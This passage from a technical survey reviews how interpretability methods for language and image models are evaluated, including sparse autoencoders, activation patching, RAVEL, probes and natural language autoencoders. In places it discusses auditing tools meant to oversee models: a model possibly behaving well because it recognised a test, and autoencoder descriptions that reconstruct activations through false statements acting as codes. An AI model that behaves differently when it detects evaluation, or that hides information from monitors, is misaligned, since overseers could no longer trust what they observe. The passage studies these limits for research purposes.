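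In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. After the agent renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the error occurred in one of 30 responses, so the original names had apparently caused it.

A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, reads the original conversation and a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour. The claim counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by 15 or less. The false claims aren't obviously wrong, because they describe edits that the investigating agent had thought promising enough to try. Since every edit has already been tested, the claims can be scored without knowing the true cause of the behaviour.

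The predictor could consult an SAE, an activation oracle, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. None of the three improved its predictions over those it made from reading the conversation alone. The result was the same for two target models and for predictors from three companies, and it didn't change after another AI model searched overnight for better prompts and settings.

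Karvonen, Ong and colleagues explain why these tools had done better on planted quirks. Some models are fine-tuned to keep a word secret, and an investigator can find it by looking for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour, however, is usually visible in the prompt. The tools generally reported both the cause and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link for 0.6 per cent of the claims whose edit changed the behaviour.

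The study covers only tools that read activations. It didn't include gradients, which had helped in Pando, and it excluded interventions because they would come close to running the experiment itself. It also covers only behaviour that a clean edit to the prompt can switch on or off, which an auditor could test without any interpretability tool. The tools matter most for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test. It is also unknown how much a tool could add to what a predictor can infer from the conversation. If a capable predictor can infer most of the answer from the text, Pando's theorem applies here too, and even an excellent tool could add little.

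## Intervention tests on extracted concepts

Researchers can test whether a network uses an extracted concept by changing the activation and running the rest of the network on the altered version.

### Changing a city's country

Suppose a language model completes "Paris is in the country of" with "France" and "People in Paris speak" with "French", and an extraction method has found a direction that supposedly represents a city's country. If it does, a researcher should be able to edit that direction to change the model's answer about the country without changing its answer about the language.

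Ablation removes a concept, usually by setting the relevant latents to zero. The model should become less likely to answer "France" but should still answer "French". Steering pushes the activation along a chosen direction, such as a Japan latent's, to make the model answer "Japan".

An interchange intervention, which many researchers call activation patching, need not copy a component's whole activation from another run. The researcher runs the model on "Tokyo is a large city", measures how far the activation extends along the country direction, and puts this value into the run on Paris. If v is the direction, with length one, and p and p′ are the values for Paris and Tokyo, the Paris activation a becomes

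a + (p′ − p)v.

Ablation and steering can give a latent a value that no input would produce. Copying the latent's value from the Tokyo run into the Paris run avoids this, because the copied value has occurred in a real run. But there may be no input that produces Tokyo's value together with the rest of Paris's activation.

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built on this idea. It includes 3,552 cities with six attributes each, as well as Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. The cause score for country is the share of swaps after which the model names the second city's country. The isolation score is the share of swaps that leave the model's answer about another attribute unchanged, averaged over the other attributes. The overall score is the mean of the two.

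An intervention that does nothing scores about 50 per cent. Swapping the whole activation scores no higher because it tends to change the language along with the country.

### What the output can settle

After an intervention, the network's later layers compute an answer from the altered activation, and anyone can check that answer in an atlas. The extraction method is not involved in either step. This removes some of the circularity, because a latent can reconstruct activations very well and still fail to change the country in the network's answer.

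An intervention test uses a direction that comes from the extraction method, so it gives no information about concepts the method missed. A successful test also shows only that the direction can change the network's behaviour, not that the network normally uses it.

A low isolation score can also reflect how the model works rather than a flaw in the dictionary. If the model works out a city's language from its country, then changing Paris's country to Japan should make the model answer "Japanese" when asked for the language, and even a perfect dictionary would score low. In tests by Huang and colleagues, country and language were among the hardest pairs to separate, while language and continent were easier. All five supervised methods they tried had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the model.

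### SAE latents compared with neurons

In RAVEL, SAE latents scored 48.6 per cent on cities and other entities that the methods had not seen in training, no better than making no intervention. The best method, a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), scored 60.1 per cent. DAS learns a direction by trying interchange interventions and adjusting the direction until they have the desired effect. This version was trained on both the cause and the isolation goals, so its lead partly reflects objective circularity, although testing on new entities rules out simple memorisation.

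The SAE was also at a disadvantage because Huang and colleagues replaced the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which loses some information before anyone changes a latent. They acknowledge that the larger this loss is, the less faithful the method is to the model.

Mueller and colleagues ran a broader comparison in a second track of MIB, using published SAEs. They selected latents by training a mask to find the set whose interchange best changed the chosen variable. They trained the same kind of mask on individual neurons, so the comparison shows what the dictionary adds. The table gives results for cities on Gemma-2-2B as percentages averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

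| What the researchers swapped | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction learned by DAS | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) |
| Selected neurons | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) |
| Selected SAE latents | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) |
| Whole activation | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) |

Latents and neurons scored almost the same for continent and language, and neurons scored higher for country. The latents did worse on multiple-choice questions, where the variable was the position of the correct answer. There they averaged 51 per cent on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 63 per cent for neurons and 77 per cent for DAS.

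These results count against using SAEs to find variables that people have already named. They are weaker evidence about whether SAEs can find concepts that nobody has thought to look for, which is the main reason to train one. RAVEL may also be too easy a test for dictionaries, since some with heavily restricted, partly random directions scored as well as fully trained ones.

### Side effects of steering

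A latent can respond to only one concept and still affect others when someone steers it. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with sentences from an artificial grammar, which let them label every sentence for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. By the usual correlational measures, the SAEs seemed to separate the concepts well. Most latents tracked at most one concept, although each concept was spread over many latents.

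The researchers then picked the latent with the strongest estimated effect on each concept, set it to five times its maximum value, and used probes on the network's last layer to measure what changed. The selectivity of a latent is

change in the intended concept / sum of the changes in the other concepts.

Each change is the absolute difference in the log-probability that a probe assigns. Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.62, depending on the SAE and the language model. These figures look worse than they are because the denominator is a sum. When the target is positive sentiment, the other concepts have up to eight values (two voices, two tenses and four subject areas). With eight values, a latent that changed every value equally would score about 0.13, and a selectivity of 0.25 means that the average side effect is about half the intended effect, which is still large.

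Steering two latents at once changed a concept by almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Mueller, Lee and colleagues conclude that latents can act on separate parts of the activation and still affect one another's concepts later in the model. A dictionary that separates concepts well therefore doesn't guarantee that each concept can be controlled separately.

The experiment has two weaknesses. Five times the maximum is far outside a latent's normal range, so some of the side effects may come from the strength of the intervention. The experiment also measured the effects with probes instead of checking the text the model wrote. The probes were accurate on ordinary sentences, but they could be inaccurate on activations unlike those in their training data.

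### Interpretability scores and steering

If a high automated interpretability score meant that an SAE had found concepts the network uses, SAEs with higher scores should be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* with 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They added a latent's direction to the model's activations while it answered an instruction. A language model then gave the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

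The interpretability and steering scores of the 90 SAEs had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.30. This means that in a random pair of SAEs, the one with the higher interpretability score is also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and was not clear among SAEs with more than about 300 active latents.

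Many latents barely steer, so Wang and colleagues also selected those that most changed the model's confidence in its likeliest next tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, this raised the average steering score from 0.13 to 0.33. The percentage gain was almost uncorrelated with interpretability (−0.07), and they conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens among the best latents for steering. This doesn't follow, because they correlated interpretability with the improvement, not with the steering score after selection. An SAE that initially steers badly can easily have a large percentage gain. The correlation of 0.30 is more informative and suggests that a high interpretability score is a poor substitute for an intervention.

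### Latents that steer but never fire

Bal's toy network shows how ablation and steering can give different results. The network outputs a strength for each of its features, so Bal could compare an intervention's effect on the intended feature with its average effect on the others. In the well-trained SAE, ablating a feature's latent typically changed that feature's output about 134 times as much as it changed the others on average.

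The exceptions were the two features that never activate their matching latents, because each feature lies opposite another. Ablating these latents had no effect, since they were already at zero. But when Bal steered such a latent to a negative value, which it can never take by itself, the output for the silent feature rose 200 to 300 times as much as the other outputs. Someone monitoring the latent would never see the feature, even though the latent can control it.

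Bal overstates the case in describing such features as causally inert and in putting their share at up to 77 per cent of recovered features in a badly trained SAE. That figure comes from 17 features, out of 22, whose closest latent never fired. Most of those latents were not close enough to count as a match, and Bal names only one that was. When Bal retrained the same configuration under stricter controls, 18 features had a close match, and three of those latents never fired but still responded to steering.

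An SAE with these settings had earlier recovered only about 11 per cent of the features, so the jump to 18 out of 22 is another reason not to rely on the exact counts. This is a small study by one researcher, with one training run per SAE in the final audit. In a trial on GPT-2, seven of 83 concepts matched a latent by a looser standard. One of those seven latents never fired, but checking whether a matching latent ever fires takes only one pass through the encoder.

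### Dormant pathways

An interchange intervention can also succeed by making the network do something it doesn't normally do. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that copies its input and has three hidden units. The first copies the input but has no connection to the output. The second is always zero, but the output includes twice its value. The third copies the input and passes it to the output.

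For an input of 1, the hidden activation is (1, 0, 1) and the output is 2 × 0 + 1 = 1. For an input of 5, the activation is (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5. Suppose a researcher thinks the network carries its input along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2. To test this, the researcher copies the value along this direction from the second run into the first. The interchange formula adds (2, 2, 0), so the activation becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

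The test succeeds perfectly, although the signal normally travels through the third unit. Swapping either the first or the second unit alone would change nothing. Swapping along the combined direction works because the disconnected unit differs between the inputs, and the swap transfers that difference to the dormant unit, which activates it.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 on the Mary-and-John sentences. They used DAS to find a direction in a feed-forward layer for the order of the names. Swapping the value along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47 per cent on average. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the reduction was only 14 per cent. Swapping the layer's whole activation slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. The layer has 3,072 dimensions but its output has only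 768, so many directions in the layer cannot affect the output.

The researchers tested the direction on sentences with new names, objects, places and wording, but these held-out inputs did not expose the problem. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

Other directions passed their checks, including one in the residual stream, the running sum through which GPT-2's layers pass information to one another. Swapping activations along this direction reversed the average preference, and the effect was almost as large after they removed the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads ignore. They therefore object to inferring a mechanism from the swap alone, not to interchange interventions in general.

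In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They regard these effects as facts about how networks distribute information, and say the test for illusions also rejects good explanations. Their example is the third unit of the copying network, which Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), includes a component, (0, −0.4, 0.8), that can't affect the output. Removing that component leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

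This result depends on the length of the remaining direction, which is only about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues rescale such directions to length one before swapping. The output is then 5, so the third unit passes, but so does the misleading direction. Because the network has only one output, all directions that can affect it become the same once we remove the disconnected part. The toy example shows how a swap can succeed by an unusual route, but not whether the test reliably detects this. Makelov and colleagues also say that the distinction between genuine and dormant units is artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden layer's coordinates exchanges their roles.

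The reply's other main objection concerns the GPT-2 evidence. The direction in the feed-forward layer changed the model's answer in only 4 per cent of cases, which Wu and colleagues count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share this task, so a component that shifts the preference by half matters even if it rarely changes the answer. They also had stronger evidence from a larger GPT-2 model, where swaps made the model recall a false fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. That effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part.

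An effect that depends on a disconnected part is poor evidence that the layer normally carries the information, whether or not "illusion" is the right word for it. In a feed-forward layer, researchers can check for this dependence by repeating the swap without the disconnected part and by swapping the whole layer.

### Mappings that do the work themselves

DAS searches for a variable along linear directions in the activations. A more flexible method could search for any pattern, however complicated. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily powerful.

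Causal abstraction is the theory behind tests that change a step in an algorithm, make the matching change in a network and compare the outputs. If the mapping between the algorithm and the network is unrestricted, any algorithm can pass, so passing is uninformative.

As a rough example, suppose someone claims that the model finds a city's country by first checking whether the city's name has an even number of letters. If every city produces a different activation, an unrestricted mapping between activations and the algorithm's variables can identify Paris from its activation and compute whether its name has an even number of letters. When the researcher changes that result, the mapping can replace the activation with that of a city for which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts, so the test succeeds even though the model never counted any letters.

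The usual remedy is to allow only linear mappings, but this assumes the network encodes its variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because without that assumption there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept in exchange for a better fit.

In MIB, Mueller and colleagues looked for the carried 1 in two-digit addition. No method did better than chance on Gemma-2-2B, and there were only faint signs of success on Llama 3.1. They suggest that the models may not use such a variable, or may encode it non-linearly. A more flexible mapping might find the variable, but that would be weaker evidence that the model uses it.

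### Making the test harder to pass

Restricting the mapping limits how much it can contribute to the result. In RAVEL, DAS selects a small set of directions, and the cause and isolation scores together penalise selecting too many. As Huang and colleagues allowed more dimensions, the cause score generally rose and the isolation score fell. A researcher who reported only the cause score could improve it just by swapping more of the activation. In one of MIB's multiple-choice tasks, swapping the whole activation at the best layer produced the expected answer 100 per cent of the time.

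Testing on held-out inputs shows whether a direction works beyond the examples used to find it. RAVEL has separate tests for new entities and for new prompts. In early layers of Llama 2, directions for a city's country did not generalize to new cities. Makelov and colleagues found that DAS could overfit when its training sentences contained only a few names. Researchers also need to choose the layer using data separate from the test set. Huang and colleagues reported each method's highest test score across layers, which may make every method look slightly better than it is.

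A random-direction control shows how much any intervention of the same size would change the output. The researcher steers along random directions at the same strength, or swaps values along them, and compares the effects with those of the original direction. If the researcher found that direction by searching, a handful of random directions is too weak a comparison. A researcher who picked the best of 16,000 latents, for example, should compare it with the best of 16,000 random directions, chosen in the same way.

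A direction found by DAS needs a stricter control, which is to rerun DAS on a layer with random weights. The direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 would have failed this control, because DAS found a direction with an even larger effect in the random layer.

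## Comparisons with concepts labelled outside the model

Intervention tests still depend on directions from an extraction method. Researchers can avoid this dependence by starting with concepts that people have labelled and then looking for neurons, latents or directions that match them.

### Network Dissection

The classic example is *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which studied image classifiers. It combined several collections of labelled images into one covering more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects such as lamps. For most concepts, the labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears.

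They treat a unit of the network as "on" at the 0.5 per cent of image locations where it is most active. They then compare these regions with the labelled ones, across all the images:

overlap = (pixels where the unit is on and the label applies) / (pixels where at least one of these holds).

Suppose a unit is on for 10,000 pixels, lamps cover 8,000 pixels, and the two areas share 3,000. Together they cover 15,000 pixels, so the overlap is 3,000 / 15,000 = 0.2. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector of its best-matching concept if the overlap exceeds 0.04. In this example, 700 shared pixels would be enough, even though 93 per cent of the unit's area would lie outside any lamp. The threshold is lenient but well above chance, since a randomly placed region of the same size would share about 40 pixels with lamps.

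The fixed 0.5 per cent also puts common concepts at a disadvantage. If black covers 20 per cent of all pixels, a unit that is on only for black pixels has an overlap of at most 0.5 / 20 = 0.025, so it can't count as a detector of black.

Two results suggest that the score still measures something real. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units in one layer with random mixtures of them, which preserved all the information in the layer, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. They also found almost no colour detectors in a network trained to add colour to black-and-white images, as expected, because that network had never received colour as input.

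However, the score depends heavily on the list of labels. For units whose meaning people could agree on, raters accepted 71 per cent of the method's labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91 per cent of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. Bau and colleagues explain that their collection had too few simple colours and textures to describe most first-layer units, even though those units had a recognisable meaning.

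### The state of a board

Board games provide exact and plentiful labels. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used small language models trained on records of chess and Othello games. The models receive only the moves, but the moves and the rules together determine what is on every square after each move. In chess this gives 8 × 8 × 12 = 768 yes-or-no labels, such as "there is a white knight on f3".

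They scored SAEs by coverage and board reconstruction. Coverage is the best F1 score any latent achieves for each label, averaged over the labels. For board reconstruction, they found latents that were at least 95 per cent precise for some label in 1,000 games, then used those latents to fill in the board in 1,000 other games.

| What the labels are compared with | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
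|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Both scores clearly separate the trained models from the random ones, unlike many automated interpretability scores. The probes recover nearly all the board information from the activations, so the SAEs missed some of it or divided it up differently.

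Reconstruction can be high when coverage is low. Suppose five latents each fire on a different fifth of the positions with a white knight on f3, and on no other positions. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, so its F1 score is 0.33. Coverage for this label is therefore also 0.33, although the five together identify the knight perfectly.

Larger dictionaries had better coverage than smaller ones that did equally well on the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues take this as a sign that coverage detects improvements the usual measures miss. Some of the gain could be due to chance, though, because coverage uses the best latent for each label and a larger dictionary has more candidates.

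The true board can also supply the variables for a decision tree. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) fits a tree to the activity of each neuron in an Othello model, using facts about the board as the tests. Earlier work had found one neuron that follows this kind of rule, firing when a player has just taken square A4 and squares B4 and C4 are occupied. Trees that used the board decoded from the model's own activations worked about as well as trees that used the true board. Having the true board let the researchers check that the self-derived reference did little harm here.

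Decoding the board perfectly from a model doesn't show that the model uses the board to choose its moves. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) discusses a study of an Othello model trained on championship games. The model could predict a move after one opening but reject the same move after another opening that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. Cao and colleagues conclude that such a model has probably memorised patterns in move sequences. Models trained on random games, like the one in the table, did not have this problem.

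Cao and colleagues used the rules of the game to label moves as legal or illegal, and tested whether they could detect illegal moves from a model's activations. Their detector, which is not trained on labels, measures how far the activation shifts from one move to the next. It ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68 per cent of the time on ordinary activations, and about 75 per cent of the time on the latents of the best of eight SAE designs.

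### A dictionary built from labels

Ordinary language can't be labelled as exactly as a chessboard, but a narrow language task can come close. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) returned to the Mary-and-John sentences. Three attributes describe such a sentence well: which name appears twice, which appears once, and which comes first.

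They used these attributes to build a supervised dictionary for GPT-2. In the simplest version, the direction for "the repeated name is John" is the average activation on sentences where this is true, minus the average over all sentences. Adding the directions for a sentence's three attributes to the overall average approximates that sentence's activation.

The supervised dictionary approximated the activations well, and edits to it changed the model's answers as intended. SAEs also had interpretable latents for the task, but were less effective for controlling the model. Since the supervised dictionary also represents activations as sums of fixed directions, that assumption alone can't explain the SAEs' shortfall. The comparison requires already knowing which attributes matter.

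### Sparse probing

Sparse probing uses texts that people have sorted into two classes, which are the labels available for most concepts in language. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 113 such datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, on topics ranging from grammar to the sports that athletes play.

They ran Gemma-2-9B on each text, took the activation at the last token, and used an SAE's encoder to turn it into latent strengths. For each latent i they calculated

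dᵢ = |average strength on positive texts − average strength on negative texts|

and kept the k latents with the largest values, usually 16 or 128. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each latent a weight, and tested it on new texts.

Choosing latents this way favours strong activations over reliable ones. A latent that fires with strength 1 on every positive text and on no negative text has d = 1. A latent that fires with strength 20 on 10 per cent of the positive texts has d = 2. The second latent would be chosen first, although it misses 90 per cent of the positive texts. This matters most when k is 1.

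Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs help someone who already has good ordinary probes. They compared a toolkit of five standard methods that work on the original activations with a toolkit that also included SAE probes. For each task, they picked the best method in each toolkit on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data. They picked an SAE probe from the larger toolkit for 14 of the 113 tasks, and that toolkit performed slightly worse on average than the one without SAE probes.

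SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement when there were few examples, when one class was rare, or when some of the labels were wrong, although relying on a few meaningful latents might be expected to reduce overfitting in such cases. They also performed worse than ordinary probes when the texts changed. One latent that detected the phrase "living room" had a 99 per cent chance of ranking a positive English text above a negative one. This fell to 64 per cent on French translations, because the latent does not fire on the French phrase.

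A weak baseline could have made SAE probes look more useful than they were. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the ordinary probes on 2.2 per cent of the datasets. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes use every token in a text, this rose to 19.6 per cent, but it fell to 8.7 per cent once the ordinary probes could also combine information from all the tokens.

The comparison shows that these SAEs add little to classification, but it is weaker evidence that their latents are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a dictionary of the model's true features might have only a small advantage over an ordinary probe. Sparse probing is more useful for comparing SAEs with one another, and on synthetic activations its scores tracked the recovery of known features fairly well.

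Some latents also matched the labels by responding to something other than the labelled concept. One distinguished text by ChatGPT from text by people 82 per cent of the time, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that collection, ChatGPT's texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space.

### What an accurate probe has learned

Ordinary probes are also an imperfect standard. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object on an image classifier's activations, using 50 images with the object and 50 without it for each probe. On new images, half of which contained the object, the probes averaged 81 per cent accuracy.

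They then collected images without a horse that the horse probe had wrongly accepted, and trained a second probe with these as its "horse" examples. They did the same for the other objects. The second probes were trained without a single correct example of their object, but they still averaged 74 per cent. The first and second probes for each object also had similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62.

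Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that probes rely heavily on things that accompany the object, such as grass around a horse. However, the second probe learns from images selected using the first, so it partly reproduces the first. If those images included donkeys, the second probe could also have learned something about the shape of a horse.

In a second, more direct experiment, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images. The accuracy of standard probes fell from 83 to 55 per cent, only slightly above chance, while that of probes trained to locate the object within the image fell from 63 to 59 per cent. A researcher using the ordinary test would have preferred the standard probes, which scored 20 percentage points higher on it. The artificial images may be harder for the classifier itself to recognise, which could explain some of the fall.

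A probe can therefore score highly on a concept even when the activations only contain information about something that usually appears with it.

### Changing one attribute

Editing the input can separate a concept from others that usually appear with it. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this for SAEs trained on the activations of image models. They first matched latents to attributes that people had labelled in photographs of birds, such as a striped belly.

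Several latents may together represent one attribute, so the procedure can match up to three of them. It picks the best-matching latent, sets aside the images on which that latent fires, and picks another to cover the rest. The group counts as active if any of its latents fires. This works if one latent covers striped bellies on sparrows and another covers them on hawks, but not if one represents stripes and another represents bellies, because the group would then fire on any striped wing. Klotz and colleagues also subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size to correct for the extra chance matches in a large dictionary.

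Next, they had an image generator change a single attribute in each photograph, for example from a plain belly to a striped one. A classifier checked the edits, and people removed failures. The score for these pairs is

TAPAScore = Δ(added) − Δ(removed),

where Δ(added) is the average change in whether the latents for the new attribute are active, and Δ(removed) is the same for the old attribute. If the "striped" latents switch on in 40 per cent of the pairs and the "plain" latents switch off in 30 per cent, with no changes in the other direction, the score is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7. A second set of images tests only removal, by deleting objects such as umbrellas from busy scenes.

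Of the measures compared, only matching scores and TAPAScore reliably separated trained SAEs from untrained ones. TAPAScore was close to zero for untrained SAEs, while a common monosemanticity score hardly differed between trained and untrained SAEs.

The two measures did not always agree. On the bird photographs, TopK dictionaries matched the labels better as they grew from 128 to 2,048 latents, but their TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. The larger dictionaries evidently contained latents that fired on the right photographs but did not respond properly when the attribute changed. Across all the SAEs, those that matched the labels better also tended to have better TAPAScores for birds, but not for the busy scenes.

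These edits change the image, whereas the interventions on cities changed the activation. The edits test whether a latent responds to an attribute, but not whether later layers use that latent.

### SAEs and human-defined concept models

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first predicts named concepts, such as "red wing", from a network's activations, and then predicts the class, such as the species, from those concepts alone. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) compared the directions such a model learns for its concepts with the directions in an SAE.

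A concept cone is the set of activations that a dictionary can build by adding its directions together, each with a strength of zero or more. In the restaurant example, the cone of French (1, 0) and food (0.6, 0.8) is the wedge between them. Rocchi and colleagues measured how much of each human-defined direction lies within the SAE's cone. They call this coverage, but it differs from the coverage score for board games.

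Random SAEs did much better on this measure than trained ones. For one network and the bird photographs, coverage was 0.65 for a random SAE and 0.25 for a trained one. For another network on ImageNet, coverage was 0.87 for a random SAE and 0.01 for a trained one. Random directions can point almost anywhere, so their cone is wide. In two dimensions, the cone of the four directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) contains every vector, so they would get full coverage for any list of concepts.

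The other measures favoured the trained SAEs. In the same ImageNet comparison, a linear formula using the trained SAE's latents explained 77 per cent of the variance in the bottleneck model's concept scores, compared with 27 per cent for the random SAE. Rocchi and colleagues therefore advise considering the measures together. They still count high coverage in favour of two SAE designs, although coverage for birds on one network barely differed between a standard SAE (0.75) and a random one (0.74). The two favoured designs also had better-aligned directions, which is stronger evidence for them.

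Another weakness of the bird labels is that every photograph of a species has the same ones, because Rocchi and colleagues gave each species the attributes that most of its photographs had. A latent that responds to the species could then help to predict "red wing" even if it encoded nothing about wings. Editing the wing's colour, as Klotz and colleagues do with single attributes, would expose this.

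A score also depends on whether it averages over labels or over latents. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 latents, of which 100 match the 100 labelled concepts perfectly and 900 represent good concepts that nobody labelled. The average match is perfect over the labels but could be as low as 0.1 over the latents. Rocchi and colleagues prove a similar result and expect many latents to have no human-defined counterpart, but their alignment measures average over latents. A low value could therefore mean that the SAE is bad or that the list of labels is short.

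### Labels from a second model

Labelling concepts by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use another model to do it. For ImageNet, Rocchi and colleagues used 3,545 concepts labelled by a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. These labels are a better reference than concepts taken from the model itself, but two models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

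Suppose a latent fires on 100 photographs of horses and on 50 of empty pastures. Its true precision as a horse detector is 100/150, or 67 per cent. If the labelling model also mistakes those 50 pastures for horses, the measured precision is 100 per cent, but if it makes its 50 mistakes on photographs where the latent does not fire, the measured precision stays at 67 per cent. Shared errors raise the score, and a large data set does not correct them.

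Sometimes the model that supplies the labels is closely related to the model being interpreted. Rocchi and colleagues describe a method that trains an SAE on CLIP's image encoder and names each latent with the word whose representation in CLIP's text encoder is closest to it. A close match then shows mainly that the two encoders agree.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a related problem in a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, including some labelled grammatical. Three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority answer differed from the label for 25 per cent of them. On those sentences, the latent matched the majority answer more often than an ordinary probe did.

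The latent may well have been right where the labels were wrong. However, native speakers in an earlier check had disagreed with only 13 per cent of the labels, so some of the supposed labelling errors may reflect a way of classifying grammar that language models share. Kantamneni and colleagues found the suspect labels by looking at cases where the latent and the labels differed. This method misses errors that a latent shares with a labelling model, so people also need to check a sample of the cases where the latent and the labels match.

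## Text descriptions scored by rebuilding the activation

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses a written description in place of an SAE's latents. One model describes an activation in words, a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed the method for Anthropic's Claude models and described it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA needs no list of labels, and nobody has to interpret latents afterwards. But its score still measures how closely a reconstruction matches the network's own activation.

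### How an NLA learns to describe

Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the network under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in the place where a language model would normally receive a token, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, reads the description and outputs an activation. If h is the original activation, z the description and R(z) the reconstructor's output, training tries to make this error small:

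‖h − R(z)‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, which makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors.

This objective does not reward readable text, and in some early runs the text degenerated into gibberish while explained variance kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin by training both halves on summaries in which Claude guesses what a model might be thinking about at the end of a passage. They then penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from the style of those summaries. Explained variance is typically 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

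In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA's description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, and the model then ended the couplet with "rabbit". The descriptions also referred to earlier lines of text that did not exist.

### False statements that work as codes

Training an NLA on reconstruction and then scoring it on reconstruction is objective circularity, as with an SAE. An NLA has a further problem because its reconstructor learns what the verbalizer's words stand for. Suppose the verbalizer describes the French restaurant review, with activation (2.6, 0.8), as "German writing about food", and calls every other French text German too. The reconstructor never receives the texts, so it learns to output the French direction whenever a description contains "German", and it rebuilds the activation perfectly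 from a false description.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. Explained variance fell only slightly, so little of the information depends on the exact wording. But a false description, such as "a German text" for a text that isn't German, is still false after it is paraphrased or translated, so these tests can't detect a code made of false statements.

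They also deleted single claims. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and initially trained an NLA on summaries in which Claude had been told to make every statement false. After reinforcement learning, this NLA explained 68 per cent of the variance, compared with 70 per cent for an NLA that started from normal summaries, even though a language model judged 99.3 per cent of the first NLA's claims to be false or nonsensical. In the normal NLA, the share of true claims fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during reinforcement learning.

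However, the false claims may not have carried much of the information. Claude almost always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even in the false summaries. Zhang and Turner trained another NLA on only the final paragraph of each normal summary, which describes that word, and it explained 67 per cent of the variance. A few accurate words may therefore be enough for a good score.

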